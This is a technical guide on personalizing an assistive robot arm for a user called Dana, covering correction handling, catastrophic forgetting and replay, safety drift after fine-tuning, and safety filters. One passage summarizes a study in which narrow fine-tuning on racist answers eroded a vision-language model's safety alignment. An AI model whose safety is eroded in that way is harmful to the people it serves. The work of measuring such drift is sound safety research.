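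Asking the user to confirm a correction probably adds the most reliability for her effort. Suppose Dana presses the right pad, with a 20% error rate, and the arm asks aloud, "Further right?" If her spoken answer is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the press, a "yes" multiplies the odds that she meant right by 19, from 4:1 to 76:1. That is a probability of 98.7%, slightly higher than three agreeing presses would give. The question must describe what the arm will do from her point of view, or she could confirm a reversed direction. A tired user may also say "yes" to everything just to get her drink. A choice between two positions she has tried would be harder to answer automatically. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that chooses such comparisons to cover what earlier teaching left unclear, so fewer should be needed.

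Weighting each correction by confidence limits the damage from bad ones, but it adds no information. It is also unfair, because the arm adapts least to people whose input is least reliable. If Dana's corrections get low weights, the system should ask her to confirm them more often, or she should get a better input device. Stop commands should not be weighted at all, because ignoring one could injure her, while an accidental stop only delays her by a few seconds.

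### Corrections from a caregiver

Dana's aide can see the straw from the side, push the arm and speak over a noisy kettle, so she would probably catch many faults that Dana lets pass. Because her corrections don't depend on Dana's pads or posture, they can also reveal a systematic error that Dana's own repetitions can't.

But the aide can't feel the straw, and because she has to leave at 9:30, she may want the cup to come faster than Dana finds comfortable. Dana's brother worries about her being alone, so he may want the straw to stop further from her face, even though reaching for it hurts her neck. Dana may prefer an occasional spill to waiting for someone to help her drink. If the software mixed all these corrections together, the arm would gradually adapt to the people who find it easiest to correct.

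The log should therefore record who gave each correction, including the spoken ones. The aide's corrections are good evidence about things she can see, such as a slipping tumbler or a straw that touches Dana's cheek. She can also suggest changes to speed, distance and how long a sip lasts, but Dana should decide on these, within the arm's fixed safety limits. If a user can't speak reliably, a caregiver may have to interpret what they want, but the arm should still check with the user, using a switch or eye gaze. A therapist could test how well an aide's judgments match Dana's by having both rate the same twenty approaches separately.

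### When to change a setting, the weights or nothing

How sure the software has to be depends on what a mistake would cost. A change is worth making if

p / (1 − p) > harm of a wrong change / benefit of a right one

where p is now the probability that the correction means what the software thinks it means. The ratios that follow are only illustrations.

Moving the straw for the current drink is easy to reverse, so the ratio is about 1, and a single press with odds of 4 to 1 is enough. A wrong saved setting could spoil several drinks before Dana gets it fixed. If that makes the ratio 5, one press is not enough, but two agreeing presses are, even with a 5% chance that the directions are reversed.

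A wrong change to the policy's weights could do far more harm. If the ratio is 50, three agreeing presses would be enough if all errors were random. But with a 5% chance of reversal, the odds can never exceed 19 to 1, however often Dana repeats the correction. Training on her corrections should therefore wait for evidence from a second source, such as the camera recording or the aide. It should also wait until a setting has failed to solve the problem. Movements she didn't correct shouldn't go into the training data as good examples for that reason alone.

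| What happens | What should change |
|---|---|
| Dana stops the arm | nothing lasting; the arm stops and the log keeps the recording |
| She says "further right" once, late in the afternoon | the straw's position for this drink |
| She asks for "lower" on two mornings and confirms it | a saved setting |
| She reports that the tumbler keeps slipping, and the recordings show it | the policy's weights, if no existing grasp works |
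| She says "lower", then "higher", then "lower" again | nothing until someone finds out what is wrong |
| She says nothing | nothing |

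## Updating the policy without losing earlier skills

After an engineer fine-tunes the policy on a new grasp for Dana's tumbler, the arm may stop dropping the tumbler but start missing the refrigerator handle, which it could grasp before. Researchers call this loss of old skills during new training catastrophic forgetting. The usual remedy is experience replay, which mixes recordings of the old tasks into the training data. It has worked well in tests so far, as long as the right recordings have been saved.

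### Why new training overwrites old skills

The tumbler demonstrations contain no refrigerator, so the training loss is the same whether or not the policy can still open one. Each training step moves the weights in whatever direction improves the tumbler grasp, and opening the refrigerator depends on many of the same weights. Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, approximate the damage as

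L_old(θ + Δ) ≈ L_old(θ) + ½ Δᵀ F Δ

where L_old is the loss on the old tasks, Δ is the change in the weights θ, and F, the Fisher information, measures how sensitive the old tasks are to each weight. Suppose the old tasks have a sensitivity of 10 to one weight and 0.1 to another, and training moves both weights by 0.2. The first change raises the old loss by ½ × 10 × 0.04 = 0.2, and the second by only 0.002.

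Large policies have more weights that the old tasks barely use, so a new task can change more weights without disrupting those tasks. Hu and colleagues measured how sensitive the old tasks were, on average, to changes in the direction that a new task pushed the weights. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sensitivity was 0.02 for a policy with 7 billion weights and 0.16 for one with 12 million. But size alone doesn't protect a policy, because ordinary training doesn't steer changes away from the sensitive weights.

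### Measuring forgetting

To measure forgetting, researchers test the earlier tasks again after later training. If c(i, j) is the score on task j after training on task i, then backward transfer over K tasks is

BWT = 1/(K − 1) · Σⱼ [ c(K, j) − c(j, j) ], for j from 1 to K − 1

This is the average change in each old task's score, from right after the policy learned it to the end of all training. A negative value means forgetting. Here are some invented scores for Dana's arm:

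| After training on | Cup | Refrigerator | Tumbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 90 | | |
| refrigerator | 80 | 85 | |
| tumbler | 60 | 75 | 90 |

The cup score has dropped from 90 to 60 and the refrigerator score from 85 to 75, so backward transfer is (−30 − 10) / 2 = −20. The last row averages 75, which looks acceptable without the earlier scores for comparison. Backward transfer also reflects only what the score measures, so a score that counts deliveries would miss a loss of safe behavior.

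### Two studies that agree more than their titles suggest

In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (March 2026), Liu, Kim and colleagues trained policies on ten simulated LIBERO tasks, one after another. With experience replay, the policy π0 showed no measurable forgetting on LIBERO-Object, a set of tasks that each involve putting a different grocery item into a basket.

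In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (May 2026), Zhu, Hong and colleagues trained π0.5 on ten real tasks. Five tasks, such as stacking bowls and folding a towel, used one arm, and the other five used two. Each attempt could earn up to 100 points, with partial credit for completed steps. After training on the one-arm tasks in sequence without replay, the policy averaged 31.4 points across all five. Its average on the four older tasks fell from 99 right after it learned them to 18 at the end. With replay, the final average across all five tasks was 97.2.

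The March study's results show that pretrained policies don't hold on to their skills by themselves, although its title suggests that they do. This table gives backward transfer in percentage points for the simulated tasks and in score points for the real ones.

| Share of old data kept | Liu and colleagues, π0 on LIBERO-Object | Zhu and colleagues, π0.5 on one-arm tasks |
|---|---|---|
| none | −69.6 | −81.0 |
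| 0.2% | −51.1 | −8.95 |
| 2% | −4.3 | +0.25 |
| 20% | +0.7 | +1.5 |

Both studies found severe forgetting without replay and none with a large store of old data. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because Liu and colleagues average the loss over all later versions of the policy, not just the last. They also stored single moments, while Zhu and colleagues stored whole recordings. At 0.2%, that meant ten moments per task in simulation and about one full recording per task on the real arm. This difference probably explains most of the gap in that row.

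The small stores also did worse on more varied tasks. On LIBERO-10, where the scenes and goals differ more, π0 lost 22.9 points and GR00T lost 52.5 with a 2% store. A small store eliminated forgetting only for some combinations of policy and task, although the abstract of the March study mentions zero forgetting "even with a small replay data size". Dana's requests vary at least as much as the LIBERO-10 tasks.

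### Do simulated tests make forgetting look milder?

Zhu and colleagues argue that they do, partly because the simulated tasks are too similar. The LIBERO-10 results support this for small replay stores, but they don't support the further claim that policies forget more on real robots than simulation indicated. Without replay, the two policies in the March study lost 56 to 76 points in simulation on the two task sets where the researchers tried this, and the real arms lost 69 to 81, which is about the same given the different measures.

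Zhu and colleagues also suspect that the policies had already seen the benchmark tasks in pretraining, so that skills that seemed retained were really memorized. Liu and colleagues tested a version of π0 built from a model that had seen images and text but no robot data, so it had no robot movements to remember from pretraining. With a 20% store, it forgot less than 2 points on average over three sets of tasks. Replay with a store that large can therefore work without overlap between the pretraining data and the benchmark tasks. With the smallest store, the version pretrained on robot data retained more, and some of that difference could come from overlap.

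Before training, software rescales the robot's movements to a common range. Zhu and colleagues say that earlier studies calculated this range from all the tasks, including those the policy hadn't been trained on yet. This last objection matters most for a home, because an engineer updating Dana's robot arm in March can't know what movements Dana will need from it in October.

### Replay as a procedure

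Zhu and colleagues' version works like this:

1. After training on a task, software picks some of its recordings at random and stores them.
2. It cuts the stored sets for all earlier tasks down to the same share, discarding the surplus at random.
3. On the next task, each training step uses a batch of old recordings with probability 0.2, and a batch of new ones otherwise.
4. Training runs for longer to make up for this. The policy needs 4,000 steps on the new task, so the total is 4,000 / 0.8 = 5,000, of which about 1,000 use old recordings.

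The paper defines the size of the store in two ways. Each one-arm task had 500 recordings, so five tasks had 2,500. A 2% store holds 50 recordings, or 10 per task, by the definition in the main text. The procedure in the appendix instead takes 2% of one task's 500 recordings and divides those 10 among the five tasks, leaving 2 per task. *FAN*, a follow-up by the same group (Hong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), also bases the size on the recordings for a single task, so the smaller numbers are probably right. If so, two recordings per task were enough to prevent forgetting in this test, and one per task cut the loss from 81 points to about 9.

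How often training uses the old recordings also matters. Backward transfer was −21.1 when 5% of the steps used old recordings, −8.75 at 10%, +1.5 at 20% and +8.68 at 50%. At 50%, however, the policy learned new tasks less well. Liu and colleagues may have seen the same effect when they drew half of their training data from old tasks, since π0 averaged 58.6% success on LIBERO-10, compared with 64.4% without replay.

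Equal shares don't suit every mixture of tasks. When Zhu and colleagues alternated one-arm and two-arm tasks, the one-arm training taught the other arm to stay still, which hurt the two-arm skills. They raised the replay frequency to 30% and drew two-arm recordings twice as often as one-arm ones. With these changes, average backward transfer over the ten tasks was −2.7.

Disk space shouldn't limit how many recordings one home can keep. All 4,000 of the group's recordings take up 35 gigabytes, or about 9 megabytes each, so Dana's arm could keep every good recording it gets. The limit is how many good recordings exist. Many of the arm's skills came from the factory, and nobody in the house has a recording of them, so the supplier would have to provide some with the policy.

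### Keeping the scale of movements fixed

The rescaling step usually maps the range of movements in the data to numbers between −1 and 1. Hong and colleagues give the formula, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, as

ã = 2 (a − q₁) / (q₉₉ − q₁) − 1

where a is a movement, and q₁ and q₉₉ are the values below which 1% and 99% of the recorded movements fall. The policy learns to output ã, and software converts it back into a movement.

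Suppose the gripper moves between −2 and 2 centimeters per step in the cup recordings, so a movement of 1 centimeter is scaled to 0.5. The tumbler recordings contain larger movements, from −4 to 4 centimeters, and an engineer recalculates the range from them. If the policy still outputs 0.5 near Dana's mouth, the arm now moves 2 centimeters instead of 1, even though the weights for that skill may be intact.

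In May, the group compared three ways of handling the range. Calculating it from the first task and never changing it worked best. Using a separate range for each task worked less well, because the same number then corresponded to different movements in different tasks. But the first task may not contain the movements that later tasks need. If the first update to Dana's arm covered the last few centimeters before her mouth, the range would be far too narrow for reaching across the counter.

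*FAN* describes a fix for this. Before any task training, an operator steers the arm to make eight recordings that cover reaching, grasping, pushing, placing and turning at different heights and in different directions. Software calculates the range from these once and uses it for all later training and for daily use. Hong and colleagues report that this did best on all four of their real task sequences. They also warn that too wide a range makes small movements hard to tell apart. This matters for Dana because the approach to her mouth consists mostly of small movements. Whoever installs her arm could make the eight recordings in one visit.

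### When an old request triggers a new task

A policy can also keep the movements for an old task but lose their link to the instruction. In *Beyond Expert Replay*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to put a bowl on the stove, then to put the same bowl on a cabinet. In two training runs, the arm at first succeeded at the stove task in 43 and 39 of 50 attempts. Training on the second task included 100 stored moments from the first. Afterward, when told to put the bowl on the stove, the arm put it on the cabinet in 47 and 49 of 50 attempts, an effect the researchers call instruction takeover.

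Replaying the stored moments twice as often didn't fix the problem, and Chen and colleagues explain why with a short proof. Two policies that behave identically on all the stored and new examples have the same training loss, even if one of them heads for the cabinet whenever it gets the old request in a situation the examples don't cover. Replaying the same examples more often therefore can't make training favor the other policy. This fits the measurements, in which the policy's response to the old request had changed 22 and 68 times as much on moments outside the store as on stored ones, although both came from the same demonstrations.

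Whole recordings cover more situations than scattered moments do, which may be why Zhu and colleagues had so little trouble. Their tasks were also easier to tell apart because each had its own objects, so the robot could probably identify the task from the camera image. When Dana's cup, tumbler and refrigerator are all in view, only her words distinguish the tasks.

Chen and colleagues' remedy keeps a frozen copy of the policy from before the update. During training, software takes images from the new task, pairs them with old requests, and penalizes the new policy for responding differently from the frozen copy:

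L = L_replay + α · d(new response, old response)

Here L_replay is the ordinary loss on new and stored examples, d is the difference between the two responses, and α is the strength of the penalty, which they set to 1. With the same stored data, they report better success and less forgetting than with replay alone, on several policies in simulation and on a real robot. The added term needs only the wording of the old requests, so it could help with factory skills for which Dana's arm has few recordings. But if the old policy responded badly to a request, the new one will learn to do the same.

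### Penalties, adapters, retraining and practice

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs no old recordings during the update. It estimates the sensitivities F after each task and adds a penalty for changing the sensitive weights:

(λ/2) Σ_d F_d (θ_d − θ_d,old)²

where d runs over the weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the earlier formula for the damage, used as a brake. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it hardly worked. On LIBERO-Object, π0 lost 60.8 points with EWC and 69.6 without it, while GR00T lost slightly more with EWC than without. One likely reason is that the sensitivities hold only close to the old weights, and fine-tuning moves further than that. The penalty can also hold back new learning. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with a different kind of training, EWC cut the gain on one set of tasks from 24 points to 9.

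Giving each task its own adapter keeps new training from overwriting earlier skills. Zhu and colleagues mention one such method, CLARE. Hu and colleagues tried a similar one that by design forgot nothing, and its average success was within 2 points of their best method's. But nothing learned on one task helps with another, so a gentler approach learned with the tumbler wouldn't carry over to the cup. The robot also needs a way to choose the right adapter for each request. And earlier skills are no longer protected if the engineer has to retrain the shared image encoder, as Ferchau and colleagues did to get good results on their assembly tasks.

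Training the same adapter in every update does not protect the arm's earlier skills. Liu and colleagues used adapters for the language and movement parts of π0, and the model still lost much of its earlier skill without replay.

Retraining the original policy on all the data at once (joint training) means that no task comes last, but in Zhu and colleagues' study it scored 82.6 on the one-arm tasks and 83.2 on the two-arm tasks, compared with 97.2 for replay on each. They attribute the gap to conflicts between tasks learned at the same time. However, almost all of the one-arm gap comes from one task, pressing a button, where joint training scored 33.3 and replay 100. Both methods used 24,000 training steps and a single random seed, so joint training might have needed longer. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, joint training did slightly better than training in sequence. Its clearer drawback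 is that a full retraining takes 24,000 steps, whereas adding a fifth task with replay took 5,000.

Hu and colleagues' method trains an adapter with reinforcement learning, one task after another and without replay. The policy attempts each task many times, and training makes the movements from successful attempts more likely. On three sets of LIBERO tasks, performance on old tasks fell by 1 point or less. It fell by 78.7 points on one of those sets when they trained on demonstrations instead, and by 40.9 when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. Their explanation is that demonstrations force the policy toward movements it would hardly ever have made, whereas training on its own attempts only changes how often it makes movements it already makes.

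For the same reason, the method suits skills the arm has already partly learned. The policy succeeded 57% of the time on those tasks before any of this training. The training also required about 50,000 attempts, which would take a real arm more than 400 hours at 30 seconds each. Hu and colleagues haven't tried the method on a physical robot.

### Skills that come back, and knowledge that may not

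A policy that scores poorly on an earlier task may still retain some of the skill. Liu and colleagues let π0 forget a task by training it on the next one with almost no replay, then retrained it on the forgotten task. It regained its best earlier success rate in 6% to 11% of the original training steps. A small policy without pretraining usually needed more steps to recover a task than it had needed to learn it. If an update breaks the refrigerator skill, an engineer could probably repair it quickly, but only with the recordings for that task. Liu and colleagues retrained on the complete set of recordings and tested recovery after only one later task. A skill might be harder to recover after ten.

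Robot training can also damage what the policy knew about images and language before it ever controlled an arm. The arm depends on this kind of knowledge if Dana asks for "the thing I drink soup from". In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a vision-language model on robot data, and its score on POPE, a test with yes-or-no questions about what is in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary picture questions didn't prevent the decline. Guessing would have scored far higher, so the model had probably stopped giving yes-or-no answers, and the score is a poor measure of how much it could still recognize. Yu and colleagues put a frozen copy of the original model beside the one they train, so that the policy can still draw on it. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the robot's movements as text and train only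 an adapter, which preserved over 85% of the original model's performance on picture questions.

### Rarely used skills and a kitchen that changes

When Dana leans back, her blanket sometimes slides up over her mouth. The arm can pull it down if she asks, and she has needed this twice in the past year, compared with about 2,900 requests for drinks. If the software stored 50 recordings picked at random from everything the arm did that year, there would be about a 3% chance that any of them showed the arm pulling down the blanket.

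Giving each task an equal share solves this at first, but the shares shrink as the arm learns more tasks, and random discarding could remove the only good recording. The software should never discard recordings of urgent tasks, and it should replay them more often than their use would suggest, as Zhu and colleagues did with the two-arm tasks. Instruction takeover is especially dangerous for urgent tasks, because a policy just trained to fetch the tumbler might do so when the user says "pull the blanket down". An engineer could also assign this request to a frozen older version of the policy, so that updates don't affect it. Stopping the arm should never depend on the policy.

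The average can also hide the loss of a rare skill. If the blanket task fell from 90 to 0 and nine other old tasks stayed the same, backward transfer would be −9, which looks like mild forgetting. Dana would discover the loss the next time the blanket slid up. Somebody should check each task's change separately and reject any update that breaks an urgent task.

Replay has the opposite problem when the kitchen changes. Suppose Dana's brother moves the cups from the left cupboard to a shelf on the right. The cupboard looks the same and Dana makes the same request, but the old recordings show the arm reaching left. Replaying them reinforces a movement that is now wrong and competes with the new demonstrations. The studies described here always treat old data as correct. Zhu and colleagues discard recordings at random, regardless of what they show.

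An old recording can still be useful if only the appearance of the room has changed. A recording made before a wall was painted still shows a correct grasp, and the added variety probably helps. A recording should be removed if the same request, in a similar scene, now calls for a different movement. To find such recordings, the software needs to store each one's date, where the objects stood and how the camera was mounted, and someone has to report that the cups have moved. Corrections also go out of date when they no longer fit Dana's body. If removing outdated recordings leaves none for a task, the aide or an engineer has to make new ones before the next update, because replay can't protect a task without recordings of it.

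## Checking that safe behavior has survived the update

Suppose Dana's current policy slows the cup within 30 centimeters of her face and stops it when she turns her head. After an update for the new tumbler, the updated policy delivers more drinks but no longer stops when she turns away. Safety drift is this loss of safe behavior after an update, whether or not task success also falls.

### How success can rise while safety falls

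The tumbler demonstrations end once the gripper has lifted the tumbler, so they contain no faces, and nothing in the training loss preserves the arm's slowing down near a face. Even recordings of whole deliveries may miss the dangerous moment. If Dana turns her head during one drink in fifty, 20 recorded drinks have about a two-in-three chance of including no head turn.

Success labels can't show whether the arm still behaves safely, because they record only whether it reached the goal, not how. In *SafeStage* (2026), a benchmark that checks safety before, during and after a manipulation, 23.9% of all rollouts completed the task while violating a safety requirement. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) found that more successful policies were also safer across all its sets of tasks combined, but within a single set, a policy's success rank only weakly predicted its safety rank. For an engineer comparing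 two versions of a policy in one kitchen, a higher success rate is therefore only weak evidence of greater safety.

Dana's corrections could also make the policy riskier, though this is an inference, not a measured effect. A slow approach bothers her at every drink but only helps on the rare occasion when she coughs or turns. She therefore has eight chances a day to ask for more speed and almost none to ask for less. If each "a bit faster" raises the speed by 10%, seven requests nearly double it and give the moving cup almost four times the kinetic energy. She might accept each increase without noticing how much faster the arm has become overall.

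A long series of corrections can also cause trouble by adding irrelevant features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) reports that, in a test with real users' corrections, the comparison methods got worse over successive stages as these features accumulated. Participants watched the robot only in simulation because some of those methods produced erratic arm movements.

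### Fine-tuning and broken rules

In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested policies against written safety rules on 200 simulated household tasks. For example, the arm had to take an object from a crowded table without toppling anything, or close a jar before lifting it. The researchers fine-tuned four policies on 40 demonstrations per task, and kept only demonstrations that completed the task without breaking a rule.

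The fine-tuned policies broke a rule in 6% to 21% of their successful rollouts. Success rates were also a poor guide to which policy was safer. π0 and π0.5 succeeded almost equally often, at 32.0% and 31.8%, but their overall violation rates differed by six percentage points.

For three of the policies, the researchers also measured violations before fine-tuning:

| Policy | Rollouts with a violation, before | Rollouts with a violation, after |
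|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 22.3% | 17.5% |
| π0 | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| SmolVLA | 16.8% | 37.3% |

The rate fell for one policy and rose for two, partly because fine-tuning made the policies attempt more. An arm that never touches anything can't knock anything over. Peng and colleagues therefore split the rate into two factors:

violation rate = share of rollouts in which the arm touches a task object × share of those with a violation

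Before fine-tuning, about 41% of π0.5's rollouts involved contact and 54% of those had a violation, so about 22% of all its rollouts had one. After fine-tuning, about 84% involved contact and 21% of those had a violation, or about 18% of all rollouts. The share of contact rollouts with a violation also fell for π0 and SmolVLA, but the number of contact rollouts grew enough to raise their overall violation rates.

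These results don't show safety drift in the strict sense, because the policies completed almost no tasks before fine-tuning and had little safe behavior to lose. They do show that an engineer needs both numbers, because the rate among attempts indicates how careful the policy is when it acts, while the total is what affects Dana.

More demonstrations of the same kind didn't reliably help. When Peng and colleagues raised the number per task from 8 to 40, π0.5 retrieved more objects from clutter, a task in which it never broke a rule, but safe completions on the cabinet tasks stayed near zero. Including the safety rule in the instruction made three policies 11 to 13 percentage points safer on the jar tasks, but made one policy 8 points less safe on stacking tasks.

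*ActSafeGuard* (2026) tests more directly whether safe examples are enough. It set its limits at the lowest and highest values in the training data, so every demonstration was within them. After fine-tuning on that data, π0.5 stayed within the position limits at 84% of steps when lifting a pot, but at only 20% when placing a shoe. Some of these violations may have been slight, since the limits were at the edge of the data, but the results show that a policy trained on safe movements can still produce unsafe ones.

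### Safe training and dangerous requests

A movement can also be dangerous because of what the arm is holding. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need nearly the same movement but differ in risk, such as inserting an object into a harmless slot or into a power socket. They fine-tuned four policies on 1,000 demonstrations of only the safe tasks, then tested them on both tasks in each pair.

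As training went on, the policies got better at both the safe tasks and the dangerous ones. By the end, π0 averaged 36% success on the safe tasks and completed the dangerous ones 33% of the time. A policy that drops an object can look as if it refused the task, so the researchers also recorded how often a policy reached the point just before harm, which π0 did 61% of the time on the dangerous tasks.

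The early versions failed at both kinds of task, so the study shows a new skill carrying over to dangerous uses rather than the loss of an old caution. That is still a problem for Dana, because an arm that might have dropped a tumbler of hot tea on the counter before the tumbler update could now bring the tea to her mouth.

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One leaves the policy unchanged and adds a vision-language model as a judge, which checks the instruction and the camera image at the start and about every 20 steps. If it classifies the task as dangerous, the arm stays still. The judge caught 77% of dangerous tasks on average and wrongly blocked 10% of safe ones. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but no threats to property, such as throwing away a ring. For hazards to people, it caught 93% and wrongly blocked 22% of the safe tasks. At that rate, it would block nearly two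 of Dana's eight drinks a day.

The other remedy adds refusals to the training data. In these recordings, the arm gets a dangerous instruction, approaches the work area and returns to its resting position before it can do harm. With equal numbers of refusals and safe demonstrations, π0's dangerous completions fell from 33% to 4% in simulation, and its success on safe tasks stayed at 36%. On a real arm, with harmless stand-ins for the hazards, dangerous completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, and success on safe tasks was 47.4%, compared with 46.0%.

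Most of the failures that remained in simulation were in pairs that looked or sounded alike. Dana's head turn is probably one of these hard cases, because the request, the cup and the kitchen are the same and only the angle of her face changes. Refusal recordings for her arm should include many such pairs.

### How much is known about drift at home

A limited search found no study that measured whether a robot arm kept its safe behavior after someone personalized it in a home. Shankar and colleagues leave testing their decision trees on a physical robot to future work. Li and colleagues' survey of VLA safety lists safety under continuous learning as a future direction.

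In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) report severe drift in a vision-language model, the kind of model VLAs build on. They fine-tuned Gemma3-4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then asked it about unrelated pictures. Another model scored the harmfulness of its answers from 0 to 100, and only the worst of three answers to each question counted. The average score rose from about 1 to 71. Further training on about 2,000 harmless examples from another subject lowered it only to 41.

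The study used deliberately harmful data and a single update, and it did not test robot arms, so it provides little evidence of how far ordinary corrections from Dana would change a policy. Its result on test methods is more useful here. With a small adapter of rank 8, the harmfulness score was 1 on text-only questions, close to the original model's, but 39 on questions with pictures. Asking Dana's updated policy model in words whether it should slow near a face would therefore be a poor substitute for testing it with camera images.

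### Rules, recordings and a comparison with the incumbent

An engineer can write the behavior that has to survive as rules and check them on every rollout. Peng and colleagues use a logic for events over time. Two rules for Dana's arm could be

G (near → slow)

¬near W ready

G means "at every step", so the cup must move slowly whenever it is near her face. ¬ means "not" and W means "until", so the cup must stay away from her face until she signals that she is ready. If she never signals, leaving the cup on the counter still satisfies the rule.

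Software turns each rule into a small program that reads the positions and speeds at every step. If the arm breaks a rule, the program permanently marks the rollout as unsafe, even if the arm slows down again. The program doesn't intervene, so the rollout can still end in a delivery, and the log records success and safety separately.

The safety rules need numerical limits, and those from a general benchmark may be too high for an arm that works near a person's face. *SafeVLA-Bench* uses a force threshold of 200 newtons, whereas the Washington feeding arm aborts its approach at 1 newton. *SafeVLA-Bench* also found that force violations come in short bursts, so the log has to record force continuously or it could miss them.

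| Safe behavior | Possible rule | Recordings to keep |
|---|---|---|
| slows near the face | within 30 cm, no faster than 3 cm a second | approaches from several chair positions, in different light |
| stops when the head turns | stopped within 0.3 seconds of a turn over 20 degrees | a mannequin's head turning early, late and only slightly |
| waits for a signal | stays outside 30 cm until Dana is ready | long waits, and requests that she cancels |
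| keeps hot drinks away | never near the face with a hot cup | the same cup with a cold and a hot drink |

The numbers are examples, and an engineer would set the actual values with Dana and her therapist. The last rule needs a temperature sensor because a camera can't reliably tell whether a lidded cup is hot.

The recordings belong in the replay data for every later update, alongside the ordinary old tasks. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) suggests that they have to vary. The researchers trained π0 on four sets of simulated tasks, one task after another, with replay. On the original scenes, success on old tasks fell by less than 3 percentage points in one set and rose slightly in the others. When they changed things such as the lighting, camera or layout, it fell by 16 to 48 points, often to almost nothing after one or two more tasks. The study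 measured success, not safety, but an arm could similarly keep slowing near a face in the morning light of the recordings and fail to do so at noon.

The engineer should then run the incumbent and the candidate from the same starting scenes and compare them scene by scene, because equal totals can hide the loss of a safe behavior. For example, each might break a rule in 2 of 40 scenes, but the incumbent bumps the kettle both times, while the candidate fails to slow down near the mannequin both times. The comparison should also count how often each version attempts the task, because otherwise a candidate that freezes will look safe.

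Simulation can find some of these problems but cannot estimate how common they are. Peng and colleagues compared simulated and real results for 12 combinations of policy, task and conditions. The results correlated strongly for task success (0.91) but barely for rule violations (0.09). Some unsafe behavior did appear in both settings, such as one policy knocking an object over before opening a drawer. The mismatch may be partly because the scenes differed and a person scored the real rollouts.

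### Limits that no update can alter

These checks cover only the situations that somebody tried. Dana's arm also needs a safety filter, a separate layer that checks each intended movement and slows or stops any that would break a limit. The update process should have no access to the filter's code or limits. Dana's request to bring the cup faster could then change the speed the policy commands, but not the highest speed the filter allows. *CarryOn* (2026) takes this approach by storing a user's preferences and separately checking the policy's movements before hazardous contact. Some filters are learned, and after any training they need the same retesting as a policy.

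Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, base their filter's limits on ISO/TS 15066:2016, a technical specification for robots that work close to people. They define two kinds of limit. Speed and separation monitoring permits no contact, so the robot must have stopped completely before a collision could happen. Power and force limiting permits contact if the robot's energy of motion is below the threshold for pain or injury. The researchers write the limit as

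no collision possible, or T_robot ≤ T_safe

where T_robot is the robot's energy and T_safe depends on the body part. They used 0.265 joules for a hand that can move away, 0.014 for a hand that could get trapped, and 0.001 for a fork that might hit an eye.

Kinetic energy is ½mv², where m is the moving mass and v is its speed. If the arm and cup hit like a 2-kilogram object, a limit of 0.265 joules allows about 51 centimeters a second, and a limit of 0.001 joules allows about 3. The eye limit is for a head that is free to move. Dana's head rests against a pad, so it couldn't move back if a straw pressed on it, and she may need a lower limit.

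### Braking along the planned path

A filter can make a policy fail by pushing the arm into positions that no demonstration covered. This is a known difficulty with control barrier functions, a common kind of filter that changes the intended movement just enough to keep the arm out of an unsafe region. Römer and colleagues' filter changes only the timing and keeps the arm on its path:

1. The policy produces a chunk of movements from the camera images and joint angles. It receives no speed measurements, so braking doesn't confront it with unfamiliar input.
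2. Software adds up the movements to get a series of positions, then calculates the fastest path through them that respects the joints' limits.
3. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter takes the latest measured position of the person and works out everywhere they could be in the next moments. It allows for their highest possible speed, sensor delay and measurement error.
4. It also works out where the arm would be if it continued briefly and then braked to a stop on the same path.
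5. If the two regions don't overlap, or any contact would stay below the energy limit, the arm continues.
6. Otherwise, the arm follows the last braking plan that passed the check. It resumes when a new plan passes.

The arm moves only while it has a stopping plan that has already passed its safety check, so it can always stop safely as long as the measurements are accurate and the assumptions hold.

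The researchers tested the filter on a real arm that brought a fork to a printed face with a hole for the mouth. The policy succeeded in 63% of 30 attempts both with and without the filter. The arm was over the energy limit 85% of the time without the filter and never with it. A trial with a real person also went well, but the researchers report no numbers for it.

A real arm sorting blocks while a person reached into the same area succeeded in 80% of attempts with path-consistent braking and 43% with a control barrier function. In simulation, path-consistent braking averaged 72% success under force limits and 69% under separation limits, compared with 4% for the control barrier function. The control barrier function may have been badly suited to the simulated test, so the results from the real arm are probably a better guide to how the methods compare.

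The force limits did not measurably reduce the success rate in this simulation. An unfiltered policy scored 91%, but it used a different controller. With the new controller, success fell to 70% even with the filter switched off. Römer and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to small errors in converting gripper positions into joint movements.

The guarantee holds only if the system locates the person to within a fixed error. In Dana's kitchen, the cup could hide her face from the camera, or sunlight could make the face detector fail. If the system loses track of her head, it should stop the arm, because she could be anywhere within reach. A spasm could also move her head faster than the filter allows for. A stopped arm counts as safe even if she coughs and hits the straw herself, so the straw should be soft.

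A good filter can hide safety drift in the policy. If a candidate no longer slows down near Dana's face, the filter will slow the arm instead, and the rollouts will show no violations. The engineer should therefore log the policy's commands as well as the arm's actual motion. If the filter had to brake in 3 of 40 approaches with the incumbent and 30 of 40 with the candidate, the candidate has lost the behavior, and Dana's safety near the straw now depends on the head tracker working every time.

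## Testing an updated policy before it acts near the user

Suppose a candidate policy no longer drops Dana's tumbler. Before it brings a straw to her mouth, an engineer has to check that it still does everything else the current policy does. A trial on the real arm takes a couple of minutes, and a failure close to her face could hurt her, so it makes sense to begin with tests that can't hurt anyone and move on to the next test only when the candidate passes.

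| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| recorded data | movements on the wrong scale, a missing camera, no reaction to a turned head | what happens once the candidate departs from the recording |
| simulated copy of the home | collisions, missed grasps, poor reactions to sudden changes | slips, spills and anything the scan left out |
| learned world model | some failures with things that are hard to simulate, such as cloth | often, how and when the policy fails |
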